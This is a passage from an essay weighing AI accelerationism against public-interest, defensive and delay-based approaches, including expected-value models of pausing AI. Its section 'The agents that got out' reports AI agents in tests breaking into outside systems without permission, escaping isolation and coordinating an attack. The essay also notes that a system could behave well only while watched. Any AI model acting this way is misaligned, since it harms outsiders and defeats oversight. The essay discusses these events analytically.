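In a market, people's influence depends on how much they can pay, and several critics think this is the wrong basis for deciding what AI is for. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (Okolo, 2025), published in Science, proposes to invert accelerationism by aligning AI with public values instead of private interests alone, and by making it democratically accountable. Public funding could matter for, say, a language with 200,000 speakers, most of them poor farmers. A speech program for them might save lives by letting nurses give advice over the phone, but no company would make much money from it. A public body could pay for the program and let companies compete to build it.

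In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane welcomed the inclusion of public interest AI on the agenda of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. But she objected that the summit had overlooked state-backed surveillance and the growing concentration of markets and corporate power. Verdon shares at least her worry about concentration.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and blame the pursuit of growth itself. They accuse effective accelerationists of "blind faith in markets" and of wanting an eighteenth-century economic system to manage twenty-first-century technology. They would cap data centres' energy use and tax environmental damage. They would also turn the leading laboratories into non-profits or replace them with an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

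The caps and taxes address harm to strangers directly, and most economists accept taxes of this kind. Public ownership is less certain to prevent racing. During the Cold War, governments controlled the production of nuclear weapons and raced anyway. An international laboratory would avoid a race if every major power joined, but it would also come close to the single controller that Verdon fears.

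O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that AGI could remove the old objection to planning by calculating how best to meet everyone's needs. That answers a different objection from Hayek's, which was that the facts never reach the planner. A ministry with a faster computer still wouldn't know about the half-empty steamer. An AGI could learn a lot by talking with everyone every day, but only if people told it the truth, including about things they would rather keep from the state. Verdon adds that even an AI chief executive would struggle if 10,000 people reported directly to it. He thinks large organisations work better when each level handles its own problems.

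In Citation Needed, Molly White objects to the whole debate between effective altruists and effective accelerationists. She argues that both sides assume AGI is close, one fearing it and the other celebrating it. In her view, this benefits AI companies by drawing attention away from the people AI harms now, such as badly paid workers who prepare its training data, artists who lose their rights, and people whom biased algorithms treat unfairly.

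In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is reassuring about the public but not about legislators, who have limited time and hear mostly from companies. White's criticism of accelerationists is also stronger than her criticism of the other side. Mandatory independent testing could detect biased algorithms as well as dangerous capabilities, and accelerationists would oppose it for either purpose.

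### Speeding up the shields

Vitalik Buterin accepts much of what accelerationists say about power but, unlike them, thinks it matters which technologies come first. In "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, he agreed that technology has mostly been good and that delay does harm, but he didn't expect the profit motive to produce the right inventions in the right order. He also shared Verdon's fear of monopoly. In nine informal Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by a decade or controlled by a single group, and a majority chose the delay every time.

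Buterin called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His model was Switzerland. Its mountains make it easy to defend, so its cantons could govern themselves without a powerful ruler to protect them. Technology can also make defence easier. Vaccines and better indoor air make epidemics easier to stop, and secure software makes computers harder to break into. People who can protect themselves have less need for a government that watches everyone, so Buterin would speed up these technologies first.

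Markets tend to underpay for protective technologies such as air filters, because much of the benefit goes to other people. A school that cleans its air also protects the pupils' grandparents, who don't pay for the filter. Someone has to subsidise these technologies, and Buterin has spent years working on ways for many people to fund them together, so that no ministry has to choose what gets funded.

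The harder problem is that many technologies are equally useful for defence and attack. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help owners fix them and attackers exploit them. OpenAI tried to help defenders first when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group, Axios reported, but this let one company decide who counts as a defender. In cases like this, d/acc's followers have to choose between defence and decentralisation.

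In his January 2025 update, "d/acc: one year later", Buterin worried that powerful AI might arrive before the defences were ready. He proposed starting with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he favoured a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. One permit would cover every chip, so nobody could use the system to switch off only an enemy's machines.

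Buterin favours decentralisation, so his support for a global off switch is odd. He would argue that its keyholders could use it only to stop everyone, not to give anyone orders. His proposal is the most useful of those that begin from accelerationist premises, because he treats the market's failures as problems to correct one at a time.

### The agents that got out

Several incidents in 2026 tested how well the leading AI companies regulate themselves. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face without permission. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April.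 Anthropic reported a fourth case in September, and the Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

The companies responded faster than any legislature could have. They published accounts of what went wrong, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack. Both companies paused some of their work. An accelerationist can fairly say that none of this required a new law, and that the companies did it to protect their reputations, as Verdon would expect.

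But pressure from customers didn't prevent the break-ins. The agents were in tests or in training and nobody had bought them, so nobody could have punished the companies by choosing a more reliable competitor. The harm fell on outsiders, as in the example of the hospitals. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Investors don't seem to have been put off either. On 29 September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March.

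The attack on Hugging Face also weakens the hope that AI systems will police one another, since hundreds of them cooperated in it. The evidence is limited because the agents all came from one company. A competitor's agents might have reported the attack or joined it.

The companies were also under government pressure. Breaking into computers was already a crime, a senator had opened an inquiry, and an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. On 9 September, OpenAI itself had called for mandatory national rules. Verdon might suspect it of wanting rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Even if he were right, OpenAI had the most recent experience of self-regulation and was saying that it wasn't enough.

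The White House preferred the voluntary accord of 29 September, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Gizmodo reported that he later chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

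In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded AI companies to make voluntary commitments on safety and security, and the results give some idea of what to expect from such promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked 16 companies' public disclosures against those commitments in 2025. On average the companies scored just over half marks, and only 17 percent for protecting their models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but the public couldn't tell which.

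Whether the new auditors do better will probably depend on who pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894, by contrast tested electrical goods with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money whenever a faulty lamp burned down a house they insured. It was private, as Verdon would want, and had good reason to be strict. The accord has no equivalent of those insurers, because it doesn't require anyone to cover the damage if an AI system breaks into a stranger's computers.

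## Is faster progress better?

An accelerationist who admits that markets will sometimes steer AI badly can still argue that slowing AI down would kill more people than it saved. This is the fourth premise, that faster progress is better and stagnation is a greater danger than AI. Andreessen puts it most strongly, calling deaths from delayed AI a form of murder. Judging that charge requires estimating how many people a delay would kill and how many it might save.

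### The record so far

Around 1800, more than 40 percent of children died before they were five. The UN estimates that 9.3 percent did in 1990 and 3.7 percent in 2023. The share of the world's population living on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's current measure of extreme poverty, fell from about 43 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2025. Life expectancy at birth has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to about 73 today.

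Technology made much of this possible, but markets and speed were not the only causes. Diarrhoea used to kill millions of small children a year, and a solution of sugar, salt and clean water can prevent most of those deaths. The ingredients cost pennies, so companies had little to gain by spreading the idea. In the 1980s the charity BRAC sent workers to more than 12 million homes in Bangladesh to teach mothers to mix it.

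The record is good evidence that people are better off with modern technology than without it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because past cases are a reliable guide to a new one only if it shares whatever made them turn out well. With most technologies, people survived their mistakes and learned from them. In the late nineteenth century, hundreds of steam boilers exploded in the United States every year. After an explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state wrote safety rules for boilers, and other states followed. Inspecting an AI system may be less reliable than inspecting a boiler, because a system that could tell when it was being tested might behave well until the test was over.

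Humanity's survival of its past inventions is also less reassuring than it seems. If each of fifty major inventions had carried a 1 percent risk of wiping out humanity, there would still have been about a 60 percent chance of surviving them all. And if one of them had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to examine the record.

### Progress for whom?

Technological progress has often been bad for people with less advanced technology. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. Progress has been even worse for animals. By 2005, breeders had produced meat chickens that weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a breed from 1957. This made chicken cheap, but many of the birds grew too heavy to walk properly.

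If AI systems became much more capable than people, the treatment of weaker groups by stronger ones, and of chickens by people, might be a better guide to the effects of progress than antibiotics or electric light. Weaker groups have sometimes recovered their freedom because they fought back or the stronger side relented. Chickens can't organise, so they depend entirely on human sympathy.

The comparison also has weaknesses, since the Sudanese had no say in how British officers were trained, whereas engineers can shape an AI system before they release it. People will expect AI to go well if they start from the history of medicine and badly if they start from the history of conquest. To decide which expectation is right, they need evidence about how well engineers can control AI itself.

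### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73 percent. Suppose a new AI system would end all death as soon as its makers released it, but might kill everyone instead. Waiting a year would mean 60 million deaths. If safety researchers used that year to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, they would save 82 million lives on average, so the wait would be worthwhile. Waiting would break even if their work cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

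This limits how long anyone should wait. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Someone who accepted that figure could justify waiting at most about seven years, even if the wait removed the risk completely.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

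| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all death | 0.73 percentage points |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 |
| AI saves the same people, but each lives only ten more years | 0.18 |
| A 50 percent risk of extinction remains whenever people release AI | 0.37 |
| Other medical advances have already prevented 90 percent of deaths | 0.07 |
| 100 billion future people count as much as those alive now | 0.06 |
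| AI prevents no deaths but makes everyone's life twice as good | 1.25 |

The third row compares years of life instead of lives, since people now alive would lose about 40 years each in an extinction. The figure in the fourth row is lower than the one in the first because half the people an early release was meant to save would die in the catastrophe anyway.

Judging by the fifth row, researchers might reduce the harm from waiting by using narrower AI systems to find drugs while they postponed more general ones. If those drugs worked, far fewer people would die because of a pause in building general AI. Andreessen argues as if AI were a single thing that people either have or go without.

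The last row supports faster progress. A person with 40 years left would live one of those years at the present standard instead of at one twice as good. That loses the equivalent of half a year of the better life, or 1.25 percent of 40 such years. But doubling the quality of everyone's life would be hard. Most people in rich countries already have enough to eat and a warm house, and a second house wouldn't make their lives twice as good.

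Andreessen is right that delay has victims, and advocates of a pause should count them. A woman who dies of cancer the year before AI finds a cure has lost as much as someone whom an AI system kills. But his argument supports speed only if a year's delay would improve safety too little to justify the deaths it causes, and he doesn't show that.

### Bostrom's two answers

Nick Bostrom has argued on both sides of this question. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he took into account everyone who might ever live. If humanity could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1 percent of that time. He concluded that people who want to maximise happiness over the whole future should worry much more about safety than about speed.

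Even on that view, people can't wait forever, because something else may destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the risk of releasing AI. Toby Ord's rough estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) imply about a 7 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes within a century, or 0.07 percent a year. If he is right, waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work would cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.07 percentage points, a tenth of the figure for people alive now. Binder was nevertheless surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could become a reasonable gamble.

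Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, they would live about 1,400 years. Releasing it now, rather than never, would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

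This calculation uses only the average. A machine that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would pass the same test, but hardly anyone would want to switch it on. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such odds. He goes on to ask how long people should wait if safety research is making the release less dangerous. His formula for the best waiting time is:

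t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the current risk that AI would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before release and m₁ after a successful release. If the result is negative, people should release the system immediately.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year. With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 before the release and 1 in 1,400 after it, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. The wait is so short because the first year of research cuts the risk by two percentage points, which barely makes up for the deaths during that year.

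But 1 in 40 is 2.5 percent, which would mean 205 million deaths next year instead of 60 million. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent does give an average of 40 more years, but in reality the rate starts lower and rises as the people now alive get older. With the present rate of 0.73 percent, the same formula gives a wait of almost twelve years. That is somewhat too long, because the rate will rise, but eight months is much too short.

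The next table shows how the waiting time changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. In every row, researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. All rows except the second use his death rate, and the last two keep the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if it starts at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
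| The same model with a death rate of 0.73 percent | 11.7 years | 20.4 years |
| Basic model, but people value each later year 3 percent less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is also twice as good after the release | None | 6.7 years |
| People also dislike gambling with their lifespan | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after engineers have built the system but before they release it widely, because they can then test the actual system. He suggests a pause of months or a few years, and calls the strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. For example, if governments paused development too early and this seemed to achieve nothing, voters might refuse to support a later pause that mattered more. He says his analysis doesn't justify any particular policy on its own.

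Bostrom's calculation also gives older people more reason to hurry. A man of 85 will probably die during a ten-year delay, while his granddaughter probably won't. By this reckoning, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, has more to gain from speed than his students do. He nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as a defence of accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does allow for people who care about their grandchildren, but points out that grandchildren care about their grandparents too.

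In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Suppose an alchemist in 1400 had offered a potion with a 5 percent chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance of killing them all. People with 30 years left would have gained 40 years on average by taking it, but almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

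Another reader objected to counting only the years of life of people already alive, and predicted that others would quote the paper as vague support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that this way of counting was correct, only that it might be part of a fuller view, and he conceded that the prediction was plausible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to fulfilling it when he summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

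### How much risk is growth worth?

Bostrom's argument relies mostly on longer lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) how much risk people should accept to become richer. In a simple version of his model, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have reached.

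Suppose a year of life is worth 6 units at first, and each 10 percent rise in income adds about 0.1 units. In the first year, people gain 0.1 units and face a 1 percent chance of losing 6, an expected loss of 0.06, so they should carry on. As life gets better, they have more to lose, and after 40 years, when a year of life is worth 10 units, the expected loss equals the gain. By then people would be roughly 50 times as rich if they survived, but there would be a one in three chance that everyone had died along the way.

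Extra money may matter less than this to people who are already rich. If each doubling of income adds half as much to the value of life as the one before, people should stop after about four and a half years, when incomes have risen by a little over half and the total risk has reached about 4 percent. Being able to afford a holiday is a gain for a family, but it doesn't justify risking the children's lives for another forty years.

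Bostrom notes that Jones would tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced death rates. Andreessen's hope that AI will prevent deaths therefore supports his case much more than his hope that everything will become as cheap as pencils. The two benefits could come from different systems, so a government could encourage AI that tests drugs without rushing the development of AI that sells holidays.

### Skipping a year

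Toby Ord found a gap in the general argument for faster progress. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, he imagines every kind of progress moving forward by one year, so that medicine, laws and moral attitudes all reach next year's level now. Even if life is improving, whether this would be a permanent gain depends on how humanity ends.

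Suppose the value of life in year t is

v(t) = 1 + 0.1t

until humanity dies out in year 90. Life starts at a value of 1 and ends at 10, and the total over the 90 years is 495. If progress moves forward by a year, the value becomes 1.1 + 0.1t. Every year is then 0.1 better, so if humanity still dies out in year 90, the total rises by 9. People have in effect skipped the first year, which was worth about 1, and added an extra year at the end worth about 10.

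Now suppose humanity dies out because of something it invents. If all progress comes a year sooner, so does the fatal invention, and humanity ends in year 89. People still skip the first year but get no extra year at the end, so the total falls by about 1. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

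The pace of invention would not affect when an asteroid arrived, but it might affect when a war was fought with new weapons. Economists often overlook this difference because they assume that progress goes on for ever.

Speed is still the better bet in this example, because a gain of 9 is much larger than a loss of 1. Slowing everything down would be better only for someone at least about 90 percent sure that faster progress brings the end forward. If life improved only from 1 to 2 over the 90 years, the gain would be about the same as the loss, and the required certainty would fall to about 50 percent.

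But Ord's example moves everything forward by one year, including humanity's end. If AI companies sped up while safety research kept its old pace, that end might come much sooner. If everything else moved forward by a year but humanity died out in year 80, the total would fall by 87.

Ord's argument is compatible with the view that progress is better than stagnation. Someone can want humanity to keep inventing things without wanting it to invent them a year earlier. A country that delays one technology for three years hasn't given up on technology, but Andreessen and Verdon often treat the choice between faster and slower progress as a choice between progress and stagnation.

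### The case for hurrying

The best argument for speed is that humanity may be passing through a dangerous period, and faster progress could end that period sooner. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, make this argument with a mathematical model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start by pointing out that stopping isn't safe once dangerous technology exists. If nuclear and biological weapons carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year and nothing ever changed, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000. This supports the fear of stagnation much more strongly than the danger from asteroids does, because research they cite puts the chance of natural disasters ending humanity in any year at less than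 one in 870,000.

Suppose instead that the dangerous period is temporary. At today's pace it lasts 50 years, with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and then new defences make the world safe. Humanity has about a 61 percent chance of getting through. If all technology developed twice as fast and the yearly risk stayed the same, the period would last 25 years and the chance would rise to 78 percent. If the danger never faded, a catastrophe would eventually happen at any speed.

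The danger might fade because people become richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner borrow the Kuznets curve, in which something gets worse as a country develops and then improves. Air pollution has often followed this path. A family that can barely afford coal will put up with smoke, but a richer family would rather pay for cleaner heating. Similarly, richer people should be willing to spend more on preventing a catastrophe, because they have more to lose from one and would miss the money less.

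In a revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. This result is more favorable to accelerationists than Ord's, but it still implies that growth can be too fast, so accelerationists would have to show that AI is now developing more slowly than the safest rate.

The argument also depends on where the risk comes from. A person crossing a busy road should hurry, because every second on it is dangerous. Someone who has to jump over a ditch faces the danger only once, so running to the edge doesn't help, and with more time they might find a plank. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model covers risk like the road's, which continues over time. When they consider dangers that come from the act of developing a technology, it becomes unclear whether going faster lowers the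 risk. AI probably involves both kinds of danger. Criminals who already have AI hacking tools are a danger every day, while the first release of a system that nobody could switch off would be more like jumping the ditch.

Progress also has to speed up evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools keep improving at their usual pace while other technology speeds up. With one choice of numbers, this lowers humanity's chance of survival from 14 percent to zero. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! discussed their paper in *AI acceleration*, whose subtitle calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology together, so it doesn't apply if AI companies double their research budgets and the people who design safety tests don't.

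Finally, somebody has to spend the new wealth on safety. In the model, a single planner decides how much to spend. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected to the original 2019 version of Aschenbrenner's theory in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, and his objection still applies. He argued that countries buy dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The United States was already the richest country in the world when it built most of its nuclear warheads.

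Economists who study AI have reached similar conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that spending on safety may not rise if people fail to coordinate, or if AI systems' values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing companies instead of one planner. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how much the companies already have.

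Aschenbrenner acknowledged in the first version of his paper that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research soon became less productive. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of that version written with Trammell's help, advised readers not to let it change their views much.

Spending more on safety may also reduce the danger without changing the overall speed of progress. In a discussion of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter suggested giving safety a larger share of resources while the economy grew as before. In the earlier example, if better safety work halved the yearly risk to 0.5 percent, humanity would have a 78 percent chance of surviving the 50 years, the same as if all technology advanced twice as fast. Governments know how to fund more safety research, but nobody knows how to double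 the speed of every technology at once.

### What counts as progress

In 1881 James Bonsack patented a machine that could roll as many cigarettes in a day as dozens of workers. This was progress by the usual economic measures, because each worker produced more and the price fell. Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century. If Bonsack had invented the machine ten years later, many people might have lived longer.

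How fast people invent things, what they invent, and whether anyone's life gets better are separate questions. Verdon's preferred measure, energy use, mostly tracks the speed of invention, while the fall in child deaths is a measure of whether lives get better. Accelerationists often use the word "progress" for all three, which makes it sound as if anyone who opposes faster invention must also oppose saving children's lives.

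Someone could avoid the problem by counting a change as progress only if it makes life better. Progress is then good by definition, as Ord points out, but a government would still have to find out which changes make life better before it could decide which research to fund.

The direction of progress often matters more than its speed. A government with £1 billion for biology could spend it on vaccines, or on making viruses more infectious in order to study them. Either would speed up science. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if powerful AI could arrive soon, a few years in which protective technologies moved ahead of dangerous ones could be very valuable. Buterin's d/acc is a plan to put protective technologies ahead in this way.

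Ord argues that if speeding up all progress would be harmful but speeding up some parts of it would help, then speeding up the remaining parts must be worse than speeding up everything. This is awkward for people who like this compromise. Supporters of better vaccines may have to oppose faster work on something else, and the people doing that work will call them enemies of progress.

The Prometheans are better placed to talk about direction, because they want people to decide together what to build. But deciding together doesn't settle what they should choose. From 1935 to 1975, Swedish doctors sterilised about 63,000 people under laws passed by an elected parliament. Many agreed only under pressure, for example to leave an institution. The programme was a deliberate attempt, under democratic control, to remake human beings. Politicians and scientists had argued for the laws because they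 believed they were improving the population.

Wolfendale could condemn the programme because it took away people's freedom to decide about their own lives. That is a good reason, but it comes from his view of what makes life better, not from the demand for control. An accelerationist who wants faster progress also needs a view of what makes life better, and would have to apply it to AI to know whether an earlier release would be good.
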